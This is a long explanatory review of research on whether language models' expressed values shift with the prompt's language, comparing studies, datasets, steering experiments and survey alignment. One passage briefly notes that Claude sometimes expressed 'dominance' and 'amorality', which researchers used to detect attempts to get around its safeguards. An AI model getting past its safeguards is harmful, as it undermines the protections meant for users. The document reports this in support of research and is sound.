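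According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked for such errors by testing the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A conversation should get the same labels in every translation, so any consistent difference would point to a bias in the labelling model. This is the right kind of test, but translations may lose or add politeness, and they can sound less natural than what Claude writes directly in a language. The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias.

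The evidence that people agree with the labels comes mainly from the 2025 study, in which six reviewers accepted the model's value labels in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reviewers saw the model's labels and reasoning before judging them, which makes agreement much easier than if they had labelled the conversations independently. Users had submitted the conversations as feedback, so they may not have been typical. Huang and colleagues also did not test how often the reviewers agreed with one another. A better test for the language comparison would have native speakers of, say, Hindi and Russian label the same kinds of conversations without seeing the model's labels.

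Kim and colleagues found that models often disagreed even on whether a text supported or opposed a value, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on one model's labels. Marking a value as present or absent may be easier than rating its strength, but relabelling the conversations with another company's model would show how much the language results depend on Sonnet 4.6.

Confusing two similar values does less harm on these axes than in a ranking. "Honesty" and "intellectual honesty" both count towards candor, so mistaking one for the other barely changes a conversation's score. Other pairs, such as "efficiency" and "brevity", are riskier because they count towards different axes. "Efficiency" is among the values that contribute most to the rigor end of the warmth axis, while "brevity" belongs to the brevity end of another. If the labelling model tends to call a short reply "efficient"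 in Russian and "brief" in Arabic, Claude will look more rigorous in Russian and briefer in Arabic. The labels are also all in English, and Huang and colleagues warn that short English keywords may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

### A company's study of its own product

Outside researchers cannot repeat either study, because the conversations are private. Anthropic chose the models, the labels and the groups of values, and it has an interest in showing that Claude behaves well, but both studies include unflattering results. In the first, Claude occasionally expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which the researchers used to identify possible attempts to get around its safeguards. In the second, Anthropic says that Claude's values vary in ways it did not deliberately choose.

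Anthropic also argues that the method must be measuring something real because the results match how users and its own staff describe the models. This is some evidence that the labels are not arbitrary, but The Decoder points out that a match with profiles Anthropic itself has described is not an independent check. The match also concerns differences between models, not between languages. Users can rarely compare languages because few people discuss the same problem with Claude in, for example, both Hindi and Russian.

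Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot research project on Claude's use with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A similar arrangement could let another team relabel a sample of the conversations behind the language results.

### Manner and moral priority

Several of the axes describe Claude's style of helping more than the advice it gives. The two opposing replies about a grown child's career would score similarly on most of the axes if both were warm, brief and confident. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the 2025 study, mentions a worker who wants advice on a conflict with their boss. Claude might emphasise assertiveness or workplace harmony, and it could recommend either warmly.

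Claude is warmer and more deferential in Arabic, but it defers to the user, so this does not show that it puts family first. If an Arabic-speaking user wants to become a musician against their parents' wishes, a deferential reply would probably support the user.

The axes still capture some choices with moral weight. Choosing whether to follow a user's wishes or warn them of a risk involves a conflict between respecting autonomy and protecting them from harm. Candor can matter as much, for instance if someone needs to know that Claude is unsure about a legal deadline. The labels also contain more information than the axes, and researchers could use them to measure how often individual values, such as those concerned with family or independence, appear in each language after the same controls. That would be closer to the priorities that Schwartz's questionnaires measure, although rare values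 would require more than 5,000 conversations per model and language.

### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, but it suggests several possibilities. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more training data. The kind of text may also matter. If much of the data in a language is professional writing, for example, Claude may pick up the values of that writing. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language, in which case some of the variation could be what users want.

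The results only partly fit the first explanation. If training pushes Claude towards candor and works best where data is abundant, English should be at the candor end of the axis. Claude does lean towards candor in English, but Anthropic singles out Dutch for candor, and Dutch almost certainly has far less training text. Dutch conversational norms, or the kinds of Dutch text in the training data, might better explain Claude's candor in Dutch.

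What Anthropic should do depends on which explanation is correct. If Claude gives gentler feedback in Hindi because Hindi speakers prefer it, making Claude behave the same way in every language could make it worse for them. If it does so because its training worked less well in Hindi, those users are getting less scrutiny of their plans than Anthropic intended. The study did not measure which kind of feedback users would prefer, but Anthropic suggests asking them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions.

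## Does the same question get a different answer in another language?

Anthropic compared real conversations, so it could not rule out that people who write to Claude in Hindi and people who write in Russian want different things. An experiment avoids this problem by asking the same model the same question in different languages. For example, a researcher could ask in English and in Spanish whether a grown child should follow a parent's career wishes, and count how often the answers favour the parent in each language.

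### What has to stay the same

Answers can differ between languages because the translation changed the question. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, seven models rated humans and AI systems on several qualities. In English, they rated humans clearly higher on emotional perceptiveness, but in Chinese there was almost no difference. Translating the Chinese term, *shàn jiě rén yì*, back into English showed that it stresses consideration for others rather than sensitivity to emotions, so the models may have answered a different question. The productivity ratings of humans and AI systems also differed only in English, and the Chinese term there had shifted in meaning too.

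The model version, settings, option order and scoring method should also be the same in both languages. The instructions can't be identical, because they need translating too.

A model's answers vary even within one language, so they would differ somewhat between languages even if the translation were perfect. Suppose a model sides with the grown child in 70 of 100 English answers and 50 of 100 Spanish ones. Random variation alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. But if rewording the English question lowers the English figure to 55, most of the gap could come from the translator's choice of wording. To show an effect of language, researchers need a difference larger than the ones they get by repeating the question and by rewording it.

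### The self and the group in English and Chinese

In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), they ran each test 100 times each in English and Chinese, resetting the model between runs.

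Some of the tests measured whether the models put the self or the group first, a conflict similar to the one in the career question. One test showed pairs of circles, from separate to almost completely overlapping, and asked which pair best represented a person's relationship with others, such as their family or colleagues. When asked in Chinese, both models chose pairs with more overlap and gave more group-oriented answers on rating scales for individualism and collectivism.

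Other tests measured styles of thinking rather than values. In Chinese, the models more often attributed people's behaviour to their situation rather than their personality. They were also more likely to reject a logically valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as the argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants.

The differences also appeared in practical advice. When Lu, Song and Zhang asked for the best slogan for products such as insurance, the models were far more likely to recommend one about protecting the family if the request was in Chinese rather than English. Adding "You are an average person born and living in China" to English prompts made the answers much more like the Chinese ones.

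Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Effect sizes in behavioral science are usually calculated by dividing a difference by the spread of the answers. In studies of people, that spread reflects how much individuals differ, but here it reflects only how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again. Suppose a model averages 5.0 in English and 5.2 in Chinese on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. The effect would be one standard deviation, which counts as large, although the averages differ by only 0.2 points.

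Repeating a question 100 times also doesn't show whether a different question would give the same result. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, criticise the study for using only two models and between 4 and 12 items per test. The original items were not public, so they wrote 30 to 60 new ones for each of four experiments and tested eight newer models in both languages. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four experiments. When they repeated the circle test with the original pictures, only ERNIE's answers differed by language.

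Sun and Wang conclude that prompt language has little effect, but some models did respond to it. Across eight models and four experiments, seven of the 32 comparisons were statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce one or two. The models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi) each showed an effect in at least one experiment. Of the American models, GPT-4.1 showed an effect in two experiments, and Claude, Gemini and Grok showed none. These effects are probably not all noise, but they are weak evidence of a general tendency because they seldom recurred from one experiment to another.

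The experiments could also have missed real effects. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the instruction may have removed the difference the experiment was meant to detect. A paired comparison of 30 items would also miss an effect of half a standard deviation about a quarter of the time.

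Sun and Wang also tried two prompt templates, one with a realistic role for the model and one without, and found no significant difference between them. This is a limited check on variation within a language. They set the temperature to 0, whereas Lu, Song and Zhang used repeated runs to measure the randomness in the answers. The two studies also used different versions of GPT and ERNIE, so the older versions may really have been more sensitive to language. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, told Sun and Wang that their criticism did not challenge the study's conclusions to the extent the journal looks for.

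### Dilemmas in up to 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested many more languages in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024). They adapted the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most scenarios contrast two groups (such as a boy and an elderly man) that differ in species, age, gender, fitness, social status or number.

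The team wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each with its two options in both orders, which made 98,440 prompts. Crowd workers assessed the translations in 44 of the languages. Each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer ("it should save…"), because models often refuse to make such choices.

Jin and colleagues measure six preferences of 19 models in each language as percentages, such as how often a model spares the young over the elderly. They then measure how much each model's percentages vary across languages. This spread ranges from 14.7 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. If these figures are percentage points that combine all six preferences, as the formula suggests, a typical preference varies by about 6 to 10 points.

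The team sorted the languages into four clusters according to how similar Llama 3.1 70B's preferences were in each language. In the cluster that includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model sometimes spared animals over humans, which it never did in the other three. In the cluster with Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur, it showed almost no preference for fit people over unfit ones. English, Finnish and Chinese share another cluster, although English and Chinese are far apart in UniVaR. The clusters do not follow any obvious cultural boundary, and the sorting method would produce four clusters even if the differences between languages were due to chance.

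The researchers also gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each prompt in 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language led to different choices about 19% of the time. The study does not say how often translations into two languages led to different choices, so it is unclear how much of the spread between languages comes from wording. (The team also compared the models with human answers, and found that few came close overall.)

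Trolley problems are a long way from most of the decisions people make. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, wrote dilemmas about more ordinary situations for C-Voices, a dataset that covers twelve Chinese social values:

- national: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- societal: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- personal: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness

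These are the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, although Xu and colleagues describe them as rooted in Chinese culture. The definitions differ from how many people elsewhere would use the words. The definition of democracy, for example, covers public participation and collective decision-making but doesn't mention elections.

The team took topics from reports in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 write dilemmas in Chinese. In each one, Option A upholds the value and Option B sacrifices it for a conflicting one. Two reviewers independently checked all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. The team then translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and one reviewer per language proofread the translations. This produced 86,400 versions across the six languages. The team set aside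 2,400 of the 14,400 dilemmas for testing.

Four open models rated how closely Option A resembled the choice they would make, from 0 ("completely unlike my choice") to 4 ("very much like my choice"). These are the averages over all twelve values, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 4.7 |
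| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 | 27.8 |

None of the models supported the Chinese values most strongly in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from a Chinese company, scored highest in English and lowest in Chinese. Mistral also scored lowest in Chinese, by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues also report that Llama's support was notably weaker in Arabic.

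In one example, a county governor has to decide whether to promote a resort that would help the economy but might damage the landscape. Option A is to promote it because local governments should be free to choose their own path. Mistral rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its Chinese answer stressed protecting nature, while its Russian answer stressed economic development and the freedom to decide. The expressed values change with the language here, but the researchers chose the example from the model that varied most. Checking whether Mistral always gives these ratings would require repeating the question in each language.

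Xu and colleagues report no comparison of answers within a single language. They ran each experiment with one fixed random seed and one set of instructions per language. With 2,400 test dilemmas, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Mistral's, but a flaw in the instructions could affect all 2,400 answers in the same way. In the Japanese instructions printed in the paper, for example, the labels for ratings 2 and 3 both include the phrase "somewhat similar". The researchers call the printed versions illustrative, so the models may have seen different labels.

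The differences between languages also depend on how the researchers ask. Qwen3-8B rated Option A nearly five points higher in English than in Chinese, but was almost equally likely to choose it in either language. Its average support rate, the probability of choosing Option A over Option B, was 62.6% in Chinese, 62.7% in English, 61.7% in Japanese and 62.2% in Russian. The table that gives this measure for each value is labelled as ratings, but its results match what the text calls the support rate.

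The order of the values hardly changed either. Justice had the highest support rate in all four languages, and freedom and democracy had the two lowest. The rank correlation between Chinese and each of the other languages was at least 0.93. Each value was paired with different alternatives, which may be easier or harder to reject, so this order is not a true ranking of Qwen3-8B's priorities. But the alternatives were the same in every language, so the stable order is good evidence that language had little effect on this model's choices.

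C-Voices may also be too easy to reveal many differences between languages. The alternatives to justice include nepotism and trading money for power, and the alternatives to friendliness include revenge. A model could score well in every language by avoiding conduct that almost everyone condemns. A choice between family duty and personal autonomy would be a harder test, because many people would defend either side.

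### Steering the answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the models support the twelve values more strongly without retraining. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for the value-aligned and conflicting options in 12,000 dilemmas outside the test set. For each value and layer, they subtracted the average for the conflicting options from the average for the value-aligned ones and scaled the result to a length of 1. The resulting vector *v* points from the conflicting options towards the value-aligned ones.

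When the model answers a new question, the method adds this vector to the model's own numbers:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *h* is the original list for a layer and α sets the strength. The researchers did this only in the half of the layers where the two kinds of option differed most, and only when *h* already pointed somewhat in the direction of *v*. They used a strength of 1, because scores dropped sharply above that.

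The ratings rose for all four models in all four reported languages, by an average of 5.9 points. Mistral's rating in Chinese rose from 63.6 to 83.4, which helped reduce its largest gap between languages from 27.8 to 9.8 points. Llama's gap grew slightly, from 6.8 to 7.8, because its Russian rating rose past the others to 99.8. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, gained only 1.3 points on average. Steering lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on general knowledge tests by less than half a point.

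Vectors calculated from Chinese dilemmas also raised the ratings in five other languages, so the models seem to represent the difference between the two kinds of option in a partly similar way across languages. But this difference may be broader than any Chinese value. If one option is usually considerate and the other selfish, adding the vector may simply make the model favour considerate behaviour. Steering also made Qwen3-8B's answers less harmful on a separate Chinese safety test, which fits this explanation. The researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the patriotism vector increases support for patriotism more than for other values, such as integrity.

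### Advice in the model's own words

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models 20 questions of the kind people ask chat assistants, such as how to sleep better or invest retirement savings. The models were Qwen3-14B, two sizes of Cohere's Aya, Mistral's Magistral and the Indian model Sarvam-m. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions from English into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Each model answered every question ten times in each of the six languages, for a total of 6,000 answers.

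Another model, Cohere's Command A, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as completeness, accuracy and safety. All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were generally worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese, but Sarvam-m did comparatively well in Hindi. To check the judge, Jain and Chopra translated some answers between English and Hindi. Answers originally in English scored higher even when the judge read them in Hindi.

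The ten answers to each question show how much quality varies within a language. Language accounts for 51% to 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, once the scores are converted to ranks. (This share is the test statistic H divided by 1,199, one less than the number of answers per model.) The effect of language on quality is therefore large compared with the differences between answers in the same language.

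To look for cultural differences, Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and had a judge model assign each one to Western, Chinese, Indian, Latin American, African or Jewish culture. Most answers were assigned to the culture associated with the question's language. They told the judge to consider values, such as individualism and respect for hierarchy, but also tone, idioms and references to religion or family. An answer could therefore count as Indian because it puts family first or just because it uses an Indian expression. Traces of translation might also reveal the original language.

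Jain and Chopra intended the questions to be free of cultural clues, but one asks about a house that costs "75lacks", a misspelling of *lakh*, the South Asian word for 100,000. This clue would push the answers towards India in every language, so it can't explain why the labels differ between languages.

A more direct experiment compared variation between languages with variation within one language. Qwen3-14B answered more than 750 questions from CulturalBench, a test of factual knowledge about different cultures, in all six languages and then in English with random strings of characters added. Accuracy differed significantly between languages (H = 45.5) but not between the random strings (H = 1.0). The strings are a good control for random disturbances, although a paraphrase might change the answers more than a meaningless string does. Because CulturalBench tests knowledge, the result doesn't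 show whether the values the model prioritises also change with language.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports a test in which ChatGPT-4o read a description of a friend and rated how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend seeing a therapist. Its average rating for recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. Its depression ratings differed much less, at 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, so most of the difference in its advice probably comes from how readily it suggests professional help in each language.

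The same experiment shows why prompt language should not be used as a proxy for country. ChatGPT rated depression higher when prompted in English, but it also rated it higher for friends who were native Chinese speakers living in China than for native English speakers living in the United States. These two comparisons would lead to opposite conclusions about how ChatGPT treats Chinese users.

### Which differences recur across models

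All five models that Jain and Chopra tested gave their best advice in English, but no difference in values between languages is as consistent. GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 emphasised the group more in Chinese, but the eight newer models showed no such general effect. Political answers may differ more consistently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found both GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. But those answers concern particular political questions and don't show how a model would weigh family duty against autonomy.

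The effect of language on personality scores also varies by model. In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, five chatbots completed a 60-item personality questionnaire in English and Mandarin, and one of them also completed it in French. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT-4o scored slightly higher on open-mindedness in Mandarin than in English, while DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. Both differences were less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The questionnaire measures traits rather than values, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Without Persons?* that it is unclear whether such tests apply to language models at all.

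An average over models can make one model's behaviour look like a general effect. In C-Voices, support for the Chinese values averaged 7.5 points lower in Chinese than in English across four models, but only 1.9 points lower without Mistral. One of the other three models, Qwen2.5-32B, had almost the same score in both languages.

Averaging over values can hide differences between languages. Qwen3-8B's average support rate varied by only one percentage point between languages, but Chinese prompts produced its highest support for the rule of law (66.9%, compared with 63.2% in Russian) and its lowest support for freedom (55.4%, compared with 57.9% in English).

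## Do answers in a language match the values of its speakers?

When a model answers differently in Arabic than in English, its Arabic answers may be closer to what Arabic speakers think or further from it. Researchers can only find out by comparing the model's answers with people's. UniVaR's map contains only models, so its clusters of languages cannot show which is true.

Suppose 20% of a language's speakers say that a grown child should always follow a parent's wish about a career, 40% say usually, 30% say seldom and 10% say never. A model asked the same question in English answers "never". The table shows how far each answer the model could give in the speakers' language would be from its English answer and from the speakers' answers. The distances are Wasserstein distances, scaled from 0 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

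| Answer in the speakers' language | Shift from the English answer | Distance from the speakers | Closer by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0.567 | 0 |
| Seldom | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Usually | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| Always | 1 | 0.433 | 0.133 |

Changing to "always" is the largest shift, but "usually" is closest to the speakers' answers. If the model's answer had instead changed from "usually" in English to "never" in the speakers' language, its distance from the speakers would have grown by 0.333. No answer brings the distance below 0.233, because a single answer cannot match people who disagree.

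### Three early studies

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 survey questions, most from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey. They used Jensen–Shannon similarity to compare its answers with those of people in each country. In English, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

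The team then asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated them itself, and native speakers among the researchers checked the results. Its answers did not move closer to those of the people who mainly speak these languages. In Russian, for example, they were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond worked much better on average.

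*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) found a small benefit from using the local language. The researchers selected 303 survey respondents in Egypt and 303 in the United States, matched by age, sex, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 World Values Survey questions as each of these people, in both English and Arabic. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the models' answers matched the real people's on average, with partial credit for nearby answers on ordered scales.

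| | Egypt, asked in English | Egypt, asked in Arabic | US, asked in English | US, asked in Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Arabic brought three of the four models closer to the Egyptians. If only exact matches count, it helped just two, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, a version of LLaMA 2 with further training on Arabic and English. The average gain in the table is 1.2 points, whereas the models fitted the Americans about 12 points better than the Egyptians. (These scores leave out questions on which a matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, so they say little about values the two countries share.)

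Every prompt also described the person, including where they lived, so the study measured what Arabic adds once a model has that information. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 in English to reason like an anthropologist about the person's background before answering raised its score for Egypt from 48.3 to 51.0, nearly as much as prompting in Arabic did. They point out that Egyptians do not use Modern Standard Arabic, the language of the prompts, in daily conversation. Egyptian Arabic might work better in a model with enough training in it.

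Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five versions of GPT on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that all five were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later versions to answer as someone from a particular country improved the match for 71–81% of countries but did not remove this tendency. This result shows the effect of naming a country, not of changing the prompt's language. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who tested seven models on 64 countries in eight languages. Using the target country's language improved the match, but the gain was small compared with the advantage that Western countries had throughout.

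### Language, role-play and prediction

Wedgwood and colleagues tested both claims on newer models. Their 101 questions covered 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and Spanish in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Each question came in four versions. One changed only the language. The other three also named a country, by saying that the user was from there, telling the model to answer as if it were from there, or asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

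The researchers measured how far each new answer was from the same model's answer to the plain English prompt. They also measured whether the new answer was closer than the English answer was to the answers of people interviewed in that language (or, if the prompt named a country, in that language and country). A positive figure in the last four columns means it was closer.

| | Shift, language only | Closer by, language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
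| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language shifted the answers of all four models, but on average only Gemini's moved closer to the speakers, and not by much. GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.137, which is the most they could have moved towards the speakers. The actual change was −0.005, so shifts towards the speakers and away from them nearly cancelled out.

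Language probably affects the answers somewhat more than the table shows. The study's 21,008 responses equal 4 models × 4 versions × 13 combinations × 101 questions, so the averages seem to include Britain, Kenya and the United States, where the "language only" prompt was in English anyway. Without these countries, GPT-5.4's shift would be about 0.18, but its alignment would still be close to zero (−0.007). The total also implies that each prompt got only one response, so some of the shift may be random variation.

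Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role-play. It reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from people's answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The remaining distance may be close to the minimum, since even the best possible answer in the invented example was 0.233 away. GPT-5.4 therefore has a fair amount of information about what people in these countries believe, but asking a question in their language is not enough to make its answers reflect those beliefs.

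This knowledge varies by country and topic. Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where opinion is far from the models' English answers, and on topics such as religion. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for these countries were worse than its plain English answers. GPT-5.4 also failed to predict the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported, and overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science and technology.

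Models built for a particular language did not predict its speakers' answers better than general-purpose models did. On the Arabic questions, the Emirati model Jais 2 moved away from people's answers by 0.022, while GPT-5.4 moved towards them by 0.114. In Hindi, the Indian model Airavata moved towards people's answers by 0.031, about the same as Claude but far less than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. But prediction depends on general ability as well as local knowledge, and the Jais model has only 8 billion parameters.

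A model does not necessarily fit the values of people in its developer's home country either. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey data from the same three countries, and none fitted its own country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, fitted Chinese respondents worse than any other model fitted any country. It was the smallest of the three, which may be part of the reason.

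### How far models are from any country

*Do LLMs Have Values?* compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using scores on Schwartz's ten values. Two people are 0.527 apart on average. It reports an average distance of 0.984 between closed commercial models and the human average, although the twelve it lists average 0.95. Ten open models average 0.752. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the furthest away, at 1.505, while two small models from Tencent's Hunyuan family are less than 0.527 away.

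The paper's text describes the advanced models as outside the range of human values, but one of its captions places them at the edge. The average distances don't show which description is right, because many people are also far from the human average. The centre of the smallest cluster, which contains 10.5% of the study's respondents, is 0.691 from that average, further than both Claude models in the list. There is stronger evidence that the models differ from whole countries. The largest distance between any two countries is 0.484, and most models are further than that from even the closest country. A model could therefore resemble some individuals in many countries without resembling the population of any.

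*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4. The constitution is the set of written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ most and asked Claude each one five times. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with average opinion in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28).

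On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood's description of such positions as beyond any human population exaggerates how unusual they are, because it rests on a comparison with national averages. An average can only reach 10 if every respondent says 10, so any person who says 10 is also above all 90 countries' averages.

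The problem is clearest for yes-or-no items. One asks whether the respondent would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. Answers are coded as 1 or 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have put Claude outside the range. The results still show that Claude consistently takes the tolerant side on questions that divide countries, but not that its views are rare among people.

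Advice matters more to most users than survey answers, so Pourdavood also rewrote each survey question as a request for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his 19-year-old son comes out as gay. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, named in an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". In a separate run, the same model then placed each reply on the original question's scale.

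Naming the country hardly changed the advice. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and the effect was not statistically significant for any country. Claude's position changed in 138 of 545 comparisons, and 83 of those changes were towards the named country's average. Claude deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5% of replies. This experiment varied the country, not the language. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that telling Claude the user's country brought its survey answers only slightly closer to local opinion (0.018).

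### How a better match can erase disagreement

A model can match a population more closely without representing it better. In the example at the start of this section, 40% of the speakers said "usually", the most popular answer. Suppose one model always answers "usually". A second model gives the four answers in the same proportions as the speakers, but cannot predict which person would give which answer. A researcher compares each model's answers with those of randomly chosen speakers.

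| | Always | Usually | Seldom | Never | Exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model that gives one answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Model that varies like the speakers | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The second model's rate is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.30, so it scores lower than the first even though it reproduces the speakers' disagreement exactly. It would still score lower with partial credit for nearby answers, at 67% against 77%. A developer who trains a model to maximise this kind of score will therefore push it towards one answer per question, and the answers of the 40% of speakers who said "seldom" or "never" will disappear. Comparing whole distributions, as the Jensen–Shannon similarity does, would favour the second model.

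In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues trained six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then tested them on other respondents. Training made every model match individual people's answers better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the models also used fewer of the available answers. People chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the models used 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards.

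The models did not always give the most common human answer. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of human respondents answered "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time.

The models' answers also differed less between countries after training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers changed when it played people from two different countries. This score was 37.9 for human respondents, while for the models it dropped from at least 17.5 before training to less than 11 afterwards, and in one case to 0.5. So a model could fit the average respondent better while giving almost the same answers when playing a Nigerian as when playing a New Zealander. A model that gives one answer for nearly everyone it plays also cannot represent disagreement within a country, though these figures do not measure that directly.

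Naming a country in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with Russians' answers on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians said it was unacceptable and 42.1% said it was acceptable. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave a much higher probability to the minority view, with 73.9% for "unacceptable" and 0.5% for "acceptable". Its generated explanation was that Russians generally hold conservative views.

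Models can also misrepresent the range of opinion within a single country. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) found that models tuned on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain American groups. For example, they expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

Correcting a model's poor fit for one group can also leave another group with the worst fit. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik on the five groups it had fitted worst, and reduced its error for them by 16.8%. After training, the group with the worst fit changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

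One way to preserve disagreement is to ask a model how a group's opinions are divided. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that models described a group's opinions more accurately when they stated what percentage would choose each option than when they answered as individual members. A user who wants to know what people in Cairo think about a subject could therefore ask for percentages instead of the answer a typical Egyptian would give.

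### Should a model's values depend on the language?

Some people want models to match the values of their users' societies, while others want them to express the same values in every language. Current models satisfy neither group, because their answers change with the language but hardly move closer to the values of its speakers.

The case for local values is clearest in family advice. In an opinion piece for The Jakarta Post, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound describes an Indonesian friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute and got advice to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. The anthropologist argues that this ignores the consensus and harmony that matter more in Indonesian families. Advice that might suit someone in Seattle could harm the friend if he is going to depend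 on those relatives for work, childcare or support in old age.

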